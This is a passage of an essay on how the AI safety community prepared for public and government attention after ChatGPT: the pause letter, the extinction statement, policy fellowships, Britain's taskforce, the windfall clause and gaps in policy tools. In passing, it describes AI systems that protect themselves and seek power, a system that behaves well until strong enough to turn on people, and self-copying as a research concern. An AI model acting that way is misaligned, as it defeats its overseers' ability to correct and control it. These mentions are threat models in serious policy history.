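He gave two reasons, both from before ChatGPT. He expected AI systems to pass a certain score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge that he had helped to create, in about 2023, and thought that Google would then see AI as a threat to its search engine. He had also been to a rich person's party where well-connected guests were becoming much more anxious about AI. He therefore cut back his technical work in 2022 and spent the time on writing and outreach. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, he lists the results:

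- **A competition for short arguments about AI risk.** One of the organisers wrote in the same discussion that nearly all the entries were poor, though some ideas proved useful later.
- ***X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*.** This paper showed technical readers how to analyse the effect of AI research on existential risk. Hendrycks thought he had released it about a year too early.
- ***Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*.** He worked on this paper for lay readers in the summer and autumn of 2022, then held the finished text for months until OpenAI released GPT-4.
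- **A textbook on AI safety.** He was still preparing to release the first sections in mid-2023.
- ***An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*.** He began this in the winter of 2022–23 and had a usable draft by April, but decided to restructure and lengthen it.

Hendrycks argued in the paper he had held back that competition would push companies to replace workers with AI systems, and would favour systems that protect themselves and seek power. He had noticed that this story did better in polls than the field's older one, in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on people. The paper came out on 28 March 2023, two weeks after GPT-4. He also wrote an article for *Time*, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* recommended as further reading.

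Hendrycks's comment is some of the best first-hand evidence of deliberate preparation, which is rare. It deserves a little discounting because he wrote it after the surge had begun and also used it to ask for donations. But he listed work that had come out too early or too late, and said he could claim no foresight for the newsletter because it began in 2023. An entrant in the 2022 competition also described it in the discussion.

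His choice to hold back a finished paper is more debatable. Another participant doubted that it helped, because other researchers can build on a paper published early and its author can promote it again later. Kingdon's account of softening supports that objection, since specialists cannot get used to an idea they have not seen. But the paper was written for the public, who had little reason to read about AI in 2022.

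The extinction statement is not on Hendrycks's list, and the idea for it seems to have come from someone else. But because of his preparation, there was already an organisation to publish it, with a director who had spent a year explaining the risk.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute acted first, publishing its call for a six-month pause on 22 March 2023. Many people took this for an attempt to stop AI altogether, so nine days later the institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would not cover AI research in general or products already on the market.

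The best-known signatories were Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, according to Hurst (2023). Few people at the leading laboratories signed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

No laboratory paused, and Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies, which he described as locked in a "race to the bottom". The Future of Life Institute measured the letter's success by public attention. Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) credited the letter with starting a global conversation and listed what had happened since: a stricter draft of the EU's law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House.

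The letter came before all of these events, but so did ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the EU had been working on its law for two years. The letter probably made it easier for journalists and politicians to discuss the danger, but it is much harder to credit it with any particular decision.

### How the statement came together

Krueger told the Canadian committee that he had initiated the extinction statement. Neither the Center for AI Safety's press release nor that day's *New York Times* report mentions his role, so the main evidence for his claim is his own account.

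According to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), the organisers first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, who had left Google that month so that he could speak more freely. They then took it to several of the big AI laboratories, where some employees signed. The order probably mattered, because an executive who saw Hinton's name would have had less reason to fear looking foolish, and executives who signed made it safer for their own staff to do so.

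The Center for AI Safety checked each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The checks mattered because the list was meant to show what experts believed, and one false name would have made all the others less credible.

The organisers kept the statement to 22 words. Its signatories called reducing the danger of extinction "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hendrycks told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the exact risks or the remedies, and that a menu of 30 interventions would have diluted the message. He told *Fortune* that a longer text also gives people more small details to object to.

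The center published the statement on 30 May 2023. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did Hinton and Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The press release also mentions philosophers, lawyers, economists, climate scientists, professors from Chinese universities, experts on pandemics and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia.

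Meta was the most obvious gap. None of its leaders signed, and neither did Yann LeCun, who led its AI research and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. Meyer (2023) noted in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that Musk and Wozniak were also missing from the published list. Later signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* include a former head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one researcher at Meta and Bill Gates.

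| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety |
| Demand | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Make the risk of extinction a global priority |
| Signatures | More than 1,000 at first, more than 30,000 after six months | More than 350 at publication |
| Heads of the three leading laboratories | None | All three |
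| Cost to a laboratory that agreed | Half a year's delay | None |
| Result | No pause | Political leaders quoted it |

The two organisers drew on overlapping circles for texts published only ten weeks apart, and Tegmark, Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell signed both. Good contacts were therefore not enough to get the heads of the laboratories to sign. They most likely signed only the second text because the two texts made different demands. Circumstances had also changed a little, since Hinton had by then left Google and the three chief executives had been to the White House.

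### What governments did with it

American politicians were already paying attention when the statement came out, since the White House meeting had taken place earlier in May and Altman had already asked the Senate for regulation. When a reporter asked about the statement, President Biden's press secretary said only that the country had to reduce AI's risks to seize its opportunities. In *AI #14*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was encouraged that nobody in the White House press room laughed this time.

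The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement online and wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully". Eight days after its publication he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. Given the timing, the statement may have influenced that decision, but he had met the same three chief executives on 24 May, and the taskforce already had its £100 million.

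The clearest uses came in speeches. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read out the sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023. Sunak quoted it on 26 October, a week before the Bletchley summit.

Neither leader turned the statement into a rule, which would have been hard because it contained no instruction. In the declaration they signed at Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but did not mention extinction, and neither did Biden's executive order. The statement therefore counts only as "cited". Because it was not written until 2023, the groundwork was the network behind it rather than the statement itself.

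Without that network, somebody would probably still have published a warning. Hinton's departure from Google was already big news, and the pause letter had shown that open letters attracted attention. But a new organisation without trusted contacts would have struggled to get three competing chief executives to sign the same sentence, and political leaders quoted the statement because of who had signed it. The network most likely made extinction a respectable subject for a prime minister's speech a little sooner. Krueger thinks this was far from enough, and told the Canadian committee that the world was still not taking the steps needed to reduce the risk.

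### Objections to the statement

Some people suspected the companies of using the statement as advertising. The Los Angeles Times ended its headline for *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) by asking whether the statement was a marketing ploy. In *Fortune*, Meyer explained the suspicion that the statement made the companies' technology sound powerful while leaving their executives free to do as they liked.

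This is a poor explanation for most of the signatures, because the climate scientists and philosophers who signed had no model to sell, and Hinton had just left his job. It is more plausible for the executives, who supported the text that required nothing of them but not the one that would have delayed their products. Altman had also told senators that he favoured licences for the most advanced models, which could have imposed real costs. But a year earlier, OpenAI had told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The executives may well have been sincere about the danger and still preferred rules that did not slow them down.

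Critics also complained that talk of extinction distracted people from harm AI was already doing. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, wrote that people should worry about what companies were doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Hendrycks answered that societies can manage several risks at once. Bill McKibben, an environmentalist who might have been expected to want that attention for climate change, signed because he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it would act in time on AI.

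Hendrycks was right that a government can do both, and the EU put rules on copyright and systemic risk into the same law. But public attention is more limited than space in a law, and the complaint also came from an old quarrel between "AI ethics" and "AI safety". In about 2019 a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute predicted that this quarrel might escalate sharply once the subject became mainstream, and proposed that the two sides attend each other's conferences and write papers in each other's language. The researcher later wrote on LessWrong that nobody had time to do this.

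A week after the statement, the prominent computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. Ng had no argument to refute, because the statement did not describe how an extinction might happen. It showed what the signatories believed, but readers had to look elsewhere for their reasons.

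Critics also objected that the statement contained no policy proposals. It was so short that even its introduction was more than twice as long (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). Hendrycks hoped it would inspire others to think about policy, which was a reasonable aim for a first step, but the field had few demands ready to follow it.

The statement's brevity made it easier for people who favored different remedies to sign, but it also let them read it differently. Within two days of its release, one signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he did not expect AI to cause human extinction. He had understood the statement to mean that AI was a serious risk of the same kind as pandemics and nuclear war, and the headlines about extinction surprised him. He concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.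 Because signatories could interpret the text differently, the number of signatures overstates how far they agreed.

### Later statements

Campaigners have kept using joint statements. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published one of about 30 words, which was short like the extinction statement but made a stronger demand than the pause letter. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed it, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not. AI company employees published a joint letter in July 2026.

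## Trained people who moved into government

David Krueger, who says he initiated the extinction statement, also spent part of 2023 helping the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce plan its research. According to the taskforce, when Ian Hogarth became its chair that June, its parent department, DSIT, had about 1,500 civil servants but only one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI.

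Money alone cannot quickly fix a shortage of trained people, because learning how language models work or how a government makes decisions takes years. Open Philanthropy, the AI safety field's largest donor, had already been paying for some of that training, mostly in Washington. By the time ChatGPT was released in November 2022, a few of the people it supported worked in government, and many more worked at think tanks that officials consulted.

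### Fellowships and research centres

By far the largest grants went to CSET, the Georgetown centre that studies how new technologies affect national security. Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million before it opened in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began in Oxford in 2018, also offered research fellowships. One former fellow, Di Cooke, later joined a new programme Open Philanthropy had set up to place people in Washington.

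That programme was the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. Good Ventures' January 2022 grant record, *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*, puts the cost of the first class at $2,869,940, or about $191,000 for each of the 15 fellows. The money also covered grants to some host organisations and other running costs. Each fellow received training, a mentor and a full-time placement in AI or biosecurity policy.

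The fellows started work in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. According to biographies published by Open Philanthropy, ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Ten of the 15 went to think tanks, and only three of the AI fellows worked inside government. Max Katz, an astrophysicist who had worked at Nvidia helping the Department of Energy use its supercomputers, joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich. Julia Pan went to a Senate subcommittee on space and science. Lisa Einstein joined the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which made her its first chief AI officer in 2024.

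Few of the 15 fellows came from AI safety. Only three biographies mention an organisation that studies existential or long-term risks, while other fellows had worked on nuclear treaties, public health or fairness in algorithms. The programme therefore mostly took people with useful skills and taught them about policy. This is slower than moving existing specialists into government, but it makes the pool of candidates larger.

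The consultants who ran the fellowship turned it into an independent non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programmes had both worked at CSET, and that Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's partner foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. By October 2023, Horizon was paying more than a dozen AI fellows. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer relied on three senators, including Heinrich, to lead work on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

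The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a non-profit pay the salary of someone who works in Congress or a federal agency. The host office gets an expert for free and often hires them afterwards. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its AI fellow full-time, though an aide told Politico that the fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories and research.

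Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reports more than 50 placements and says every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge also thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers. People who apply for the fellowship already want to work in policy, so the fairest test would be to compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

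### Jason Matheny and the drafting of the executive order

Jason Matheny helped to build this network and then used it. He directed the US intelligence services' research agency before founding CSET, according to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) that he gave to Congress. In a 2017 speech, he told effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good with its money and careers, that even "fairly junior positions" in government could "wield incredible influence", as quoted in Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI agenda* (2025). He also recommended working for contractors and think tanks that advise agencies.

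From March 2021 to June 2022 he worked on technology and national security at the White House, where he recruited Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's programme on AI and cybersecurity, to help shape AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used released government records to show that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the federal government repaid it each month. Taxpayers therefore covered his salary, whereas the hosts of Horizon fellows did not have to pay theirs.

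Buchanan helped restrict exports of advanced chips to China, and the news site Semafor called him one of the policy's "key architects". Because he had led research at CSET, his role makes it more likely that CSET influenced the controls of October 2022. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

Matheny became head of RAND in July 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Jeff Alstott, who had worked with him at the White House, was at RAND too. In April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to several people in a network of policy groups. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND later explained that the proposal was not yet final.

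RAND and its critics have described its part in the executive order in several ways:

- **October 2023.** About a week before President Biden signed the order, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and "a key executive action" that he expected from the White House.
- **December 2023.** Politico reported RAND's substantial drafts for section 4, which RAND's spokesperson called initial recommendations.
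- **September 2024.** Senator Ted Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to name everyone who had worked on the order or advised on it, in the letter from the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Republican.
- **September 2025.** A spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND researchers had given technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked for it.

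These accounts can all be true if Matheny left the work to his staff, but they differ on how much the staff did. "Initial recommendations" could describe a page of advice or most of a section, and without the drafts, outsiders can't tell which sentences came from RAND. In all the accounts, RAND staff contributed before the order was signed. That is better evidence of a way for ideas to reach the text than exists for most of the field's ideas.

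Open Philanthropy also gave RAND more than $15 million in April and May 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, to spend at Matheny's discretion. Those grants came too late to count as groundwork. Matheny and Alstott already had contacts and White House experience, which probably did more than the grants to make officials ask RAND for help.

### How Britain staffed its taskforce

Nitarshan Rajkumar, then DSIT's only AI researcher, had paused his doctorate to join in April 2023. Hogarth measured the taskforce's growth from that starting point by adding up its researchers' years of experience with the most advanced AI.

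| Date | Research staff |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | One researcher, with three years' experience |
| 7 September 2023 | More than 50 years' combined experience |
| 30 October 2023 | 150 years; research team three times as large |
| February 2024 | 168 years; 23 new researchers since October |
| May 2024 | More than 30 technical researchers |

The first jump took 11 weeks, which is remarkably fast for a civil service. But combined experience can exaggerate a team's growth, because one professor can add more years than several recent graduates. Between October and February the total rose by only 18 years, although 23 researchers joined. Some of them must have been very junior, or the taskforce had stopped counting people who left, such as Krueger, who had returned to academia.

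The first recruits came from DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The last three are AI safety organizations in California, so Britain was recruiting partly from the United States. Yarin Gal, who led a machine-learning group at Oxford, became research director and kept his university post.

In a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, the taskforce admitted that it could not match company salaries but said "we can compete on mission". Years of argument about AI risk may have helped, because they had produced researchers who already cared about the mission and might accept lower pay for it.

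Hogarth also needed people who knew how to get things done in Whitehall. Ollie Ilott, the taskforce's director, came from the prime minister's private office and had run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. The advisory board included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. None of these people came from the AI safety field. Without them and the £100 million, the field's researchers would probably have entered government much more slowly.

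Jade Leung joined the taskforce in October 2023 from OpenAI, where she had specialised in safety protocols and the governance of advanced AI. She had earlier been head of research and partnerships at the Centre for the Governance of AI. According to the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce, she was its chief technology officer by May 2024, and its research directors were Gal, Chris Summerfield and Geoffrey Irving. Irving had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. In 2018 he, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, as a way to supervise systems too capable for people to check directly.

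Leung and Irving are good examples of groundwork, since both had worked on AI safety or governance for years before the government wanted them. But both had most recently worked for AI companies. The training came partly from the field's own non-profits and partly from the companies that the institute would test.

### Christiano at NIST and Bengio's international report

Paul Christiano led the language-model alignment team at OpenAI before he founded ARC. He joined the British taskforce's advisory board in September 2023. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department named him head of AI safety at its new institute within NIST, to design and run tests for capabilities that could threaten national security.

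He brought knowledge that few civil servants had. But an expert who joins an agency also has to work on its priorities, and he did not simply transfer ARC's agenda to the government. Self-copying, ARC's original concern, was not one of the main subjects of the joint tests that the institute published in 2024.

Yoshua Bengio's standing as a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind ChatGPT, made him a natural choice to chair the evidence review that governments agreed on at Bletchley. His appointment had less to do with the field's spending. The review was modelled on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and an interim version came out in May 2024 as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*.

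Thirty countries, the EU and the United Nations sent representatives, and the British institute provided the secretariat. The interim report identified risks from general-purpose AI, assessed technical methods for reducing them and set out where scientists disagreed. Including the disagreements was especially useful because Bengio had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, and a sceptical government might have suspected him of selecting evidence to fit his views. The full version, now called the *International AI Safety Report*, followed in January 2025, and a second edition in February 2026.

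The report came out after ChatGPT, but the institute behind it had recruited partly from people who trained before then. The report also gives governments a regular account of the evidence that no single company or country controls, which they did not have in 2022.

### Whether people mattered more than documents

The British taskforce is the best evidence that people mattered more than papers. The government had no standard testing procedure to copy, so it had to hire researchers who could work one out. Even when a paper describes a test, someone has to adapt it to a new model, notice when the results look wrong and explain them to a minister.

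The best evidence that trained staff had limited influence comes from Congress. By the autumn of 2023 Horizon fellows worked for all three of Schumer's lieutenants on AI, and Alstott had briefed a Senate subcommittee and circulated his licensing plan. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Yet Congress had passed no licensing law by the end of 2024. Fellows could explain problems and draft bills, but members of Congress had to pass them. People from the field had their clearest effects in the Biden administration and the British government, which could issue an order or set up a taskforce without a new law.

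The influence of people is also hard to separate from that of documents, because the same people often wrote the documents. The Berkeley researchers got only a few phrases into NIST's framework. RAND's staff, some of whom had worked in the White House, reportedly gave it substantial drafts of a section. This suggests access helped, but the comparison is rough because NIST was writing voluntary guidance for every kind of organisation, while the White House wanted rules for a few AI companies quickly.

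The clearest benefit of having trained people was the time they saved. Without them, Hogarth would have had to look for nearly all his researchers in companies and ordinary university departments, with a summit less than five months away. It is harder to credit individuals with the content of policy, except where there is a draft or a test to compare it with.

Most governments had no such pool. Founders Pledge states that in the United States, less than 1% of people who earn a doctorate in AI go into government. It also quotes Cruz, who later criticized RAND's work on the order, as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, told Politico that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, and that he hoped fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary.

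The field could not have filled the gap in every country. By 80,000 Hours' figures, the British institute's 30 researchers equalled more than a tenth of the field's technical staff in December 2022, though many of them came from outside the field. If a handful of countries had recruited on the same scale, they would have competed for the same people with each other and with AI companies, which paid much more.

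### After the change of administration in 2025

A president's staff usually leave with him. Pirate Wires looked at 35 former Biden AI policy staff and found that most of the senior ones had gone to universities and think tanks, and some to AI companies. Their knowledge was still available, but the new White House had little reason to ask for it. The main architects of President Trump's AI agenda were David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, both from Silicon Valley, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). By June 2026 Sacks had stepped back and Krishnan was preparing to leave.

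The American testing institute fared better than the White House team. By May 2026 the institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and had just announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI (Fortune, 2026). Links to a safety-minded company could still be a problem for a candidate to run it. In April the administration dropped a plan to make Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, the centre's director, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal AI Safety Org*. The article also withdrew an earlier statement that Burns would leave the centre.

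Matheny still ran RAND in April 2026. In September 2025, RAND told Fox News that he wanted to help the Trump administration shape its policies, and that much of RAND's research dealt with subjects in the president's AI plan, such as evaluations and secure data centres. A think tank can adjust this way because it does not depend on one party, though it may have to drop arguments the new government dislikes.

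Horizon had also placed fellows with both parties. The Washington Examiner counted nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and reported that the conservative Heritage Foundation had taken Horizon fellows too. Senator Jim Banks, one of the Republicans who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether its fellow had helped write the bill.

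## What was prepared and not used, and what was needed and not ready

Before Jade Leung joined the British taskforce, she helped write a plan for sharing the profits of advanced AI with the rest of humanity. She and one of her five co-authors, Cullen O'Keefe, later worked at OpenAI and were well placed to promote the plan, but no AI company or government adopted it. Some other ideas from before 2023 were not adopted either. Officials and legislators who wanted to act after ChatGPT often needed things that nobody had written.

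### The windfall clause

Under a windfall clause, an AI company would promise to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. It would have to sign before it had a serious prospect of earning them, while the promise still cost it little. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed the idea, according to the EA Forum's *Windfall clause*. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) turned it into a formula, and a full report by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues followed in 2020.

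The size of the donation would depend on the company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The company would owe:

- nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product;
- 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%;
- 20% of the part between 1% and 10%;
- 50% of anything above that.

In a world economy of $110 trillion, a company with $200 billion in annual profits would owe only $900 million. O'Keefe and his co-authors give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect gross world product to be $268 trillion. It would owe 1% of $2.412 trillion of its profits and 20% of another $2.32 trillion, or about $488 billion that year.

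*The Windfall Clause* estimated what signing would cost a company in 2019 by assuming a 1% chance that it would ever earn windfall profits and discounting future payments by 10% a year. The estimate was $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. The stated assumptions actually produce about $1 billion, which a large technology company could also afford.

O'Keefe and colleagues also argued that a company's promise under the Windfall Clause would be legal. American courts judge a company's gift by what its managers could expect when they made it. The paper compared the promise to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay for running a small company and later earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax.

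"The Windfall Clause" conceded that a government tax on such profits might be better overall, but argued that a clause needs only one willing company and can send money across borders. It had a weaker answer to the worry that companies would find a way out of paying, and left much of that problem to careful drafting.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) presents a mathematical model of companies racing to develop AI. In the model, companies often gained by joining a windfall clause, joined more readily when the race was more dangerous, and rarely wanted to leave. *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (AABoyles, 2020) asked forecasters on Metaculus whether a major AI company would commit to such a clause by 2025. The final forecast was 1%, and none did.

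OpenAI came closest. In March 2019, before the paper appeared, it announced a limit on its investors' returns, which it dropped when it restructured in 2025.

The clause most likely failed because nobody with power over the companies was asking for it. In 2023 governments wanted promises about weapons, cyberattacks and testing, and the leading AI developers had no enormous profits to share. The proposal was also unfinished. It had brackets and percentages, but apparently nobody had written the text a company would need to add to its charter.

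The question of who should benefit from AI returned in 2026. In April, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" to which AI companies would voluntarily donate shares. Industry sources guessed the stakes would be 1% to 5%, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders instead proposed taxing AI companies to build up a government-owned investment fund, known as a sovereign wealth fund. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes plans to spend the money on dividends, housing and other public needs.

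There is no documented link between either proposal and the windfall clause. Both proposals are also national schemes, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues saw the benefit to people in other countries as a main advantage of their clause.

### An international agency for AI

In 2018 the academics Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization, which would start as a forum for discussion and standards. In 2020 Peter Cihon and two colleagues warned that a single global body might be slow, and that governments could get stuck with a badly designed one.

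The idea reached the UN secretary-general through OpenAI. In May 2023 the company suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. OpenAI said the new body could restrict the release of AI systems, check that developers met safety standards and track computing power, according to Reuters' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023). António Guterres, the secretary-general, said in June that he would be "favourable" to such an agency but that "only member states can create it", as The New Arab's *UN chief Guterres backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* reports.

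Guterres asked an advisory body to study the options, and it published *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024. Its seven recommendations were a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for standards, a network for training and shared computing power, a global fund, a framework for data, and a small AI office inside the UN. The report discussed an agency with inspection powers only as something countries might need later if the risks grew. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue, which can study and discuss AI but have no inspection powers.

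An agency needs governments to let foreign inspectors in, and the two countries with the most advanced AI industries, the United States and China, regard each other as rivals. Even when proposing the much milder global fund, the UN advisers acknowledged that geopolitical competition was hindering scientific cooperation. There was also no reliable way to check from outside whether a country was training a large model, whereas IAEA inspectors can measure uranium.

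More preparation might have helped with the second problem, but it probably would not have produced an agency by 2024. Governments founded the IAEA only in 1957, twelve years after the first nuclear weapons.

### Theoretical alignment research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley had worked on AI safety longer than almost anyone. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky hoped for a mathematical proof that an AI system would remain friendly to people even as it rewrote its own code. In 2013 he and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle to such a proof.

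Suppose an AI system will build a successor only if it can prove that everything the successor does will be safe. The successor uses the same rules of logic and acts only when it can prove that an action is safe. To trust the successor, the first system must prove that every statement provable under those rules is true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, shows that it can't do this if the rules are consistent and powerful enough for arithmetic. Under such rules, "if this statement is provable, it is true" can be proved only for statements that are themselves provable. The first system could still trust a successor with weaker logic, but then each generation's logic would be weaker than the last.

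There is no sign that any government considered this work, and it is hard to see how an official could have used it. Companies had little use for it either. The theory concerned systems that reason by formal proof, while a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody sets by hand.

Companies did use alignment research that was more practical. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others showed how to train a system on people's judgements of which of two results was better. OpenAI later used a version of this method to make ChatGPT helpful and polite, so alignment research contributed to the product that set off the surge.

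None of this proves that the theory was worthless, because MIRI was thinking about systems far more capable than those of 2023. But MIRI itself moved from technical research to broader public outreach, according to the April 2025 forum post *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*.

### The argument on LessWrong

About seven months after ChatGPT's release, in the discussion where Dan Hendrycks listed his own preparations, a long-time reader of LessWrong asked why the field had been so unprepared for the public's attention and why there were no "battle plans in the basement of the pentagon". The reader thought there had been ten or twenty years to train people to speak to reporters, write explanations for every level of education, and pay for advocates in Washington.

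One researcher at an AI company had expected for years that AI safety would become a mainstream subject and that the quality of debate would then fall. The researcher had planned to advise important decision-makers rather than address the public, and said this had gone fairly well. But the change came faster than the researcher expected. With more warning, the researcher would have wanted more "huge asks" ready, but had assumed that the field's demands could grow gradually as more people came to agree.

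Another participant rejected the premise, arguing that extinction had become a respectable worry, famous scientists had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, newspapers were often sympathetic, and Britain was spending public money on AI safety. The participant credited twenty years of groundwork with these changes, and thought only people who wanted strict international treaties could call the result an utter failure.

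A third warned of "massive hindsight bias", arguing that this was only one of many possible futures and that the field could have spent years preparing for the wrong one. The original questioner agreed completely and edited the post to clarify that it was not an accusation.

The questioner had also assumed that LessWrong represented the whole field. Someone who had worked in Washington for a year and a half said they knew 10 to 20 people there who worked on AI policy and had met around 100 more. Most of these people had started before 2022, in ordinary jobs at think tanks and in government. They tended to put the chance of extinction at 0.5% to 10%, much lower than many people on LessWrong did, and cared more about policies that would be useful in any case.

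The two sides were mostly judging different kinds of preparation. The field had been ready to persuade prominent people that the danger was real, but was much less ready to advise officials who already believed this on what to sign.

### What policy texts took for granted

Governments asked for some tools that did not exist. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared official texts with what technical researchers could do. The texts were the EU AI Act, Biden's executive order, a 2022 White House blueprint for an "AI Bill of Rights", and Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic media such as deepfakes.

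| Subject | What a text asked for | What researchers could offer in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Data sets that avoid bias (EU) | No agreed way to turn fairness into a technical measure |
| Privacy | Protection of personal data (US, China) | No robust way to stop language models from revealing it under attack |
| Computing power | Reports on large training runs (US, EU) | No way to verify whether someone is training a large model |
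| Models | Standardised tests for systemic risk (EU) | No tests at all for many risks, and doubts about the existing ones |
| Model weights | Reports on protection against theft (US) | Leaks hard to prevent, and methods for tracing them immature |
| Output | Ways to label and detect AI-made content (US) | Better watermarks, but poor detection of content without them |
| Output | Measures to stop "negative information" (China) | Controls that users can get around |

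A developer can comply with the EU's notification rule by counting its own computations, but because of these gaps, a regulator has no independent way to find a developer that doesn't notify it. Reuel and colleagues suggest more research on chips that limit or report the number of computations they perform.

They also want more technical experts in government, and give an example from aviation. American regulators did not fully understand a piece of flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, classed it as low-risk and examined it too lightly. The software later contributed to two fatal crashes. An AI regulator sorting models by risk could make a similar mistake. Hiring outside auditors would not solve the problem immediately, because there were few of them too.

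The paper argues for more research, and its four authors chose examples that support that argument. Some of the gaps would have remained after any amount of preparation, because people disagree about what fairness is and no software can settle that. But the need for many of these tools was visible before ChatGPT. China issued both sets of rules in 2021 and 2022, the White House published its blueprint in October 2022, and the EU's requirements on biased data date from the Commission's 2021 draft.

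### Drafts, costs and sponsors

Legislators needed proposals with the practical details worked out. If researchers tell a congressional office that the government should monitor computing power, the staff will want to know which department would do it, how many people it would hire, what that would cost, and what would happen to a company that refused. Few of the field's papers from before 2023 answered such questions. The field's best-known demand of 2023, the six-month pause, also came without a draft law.

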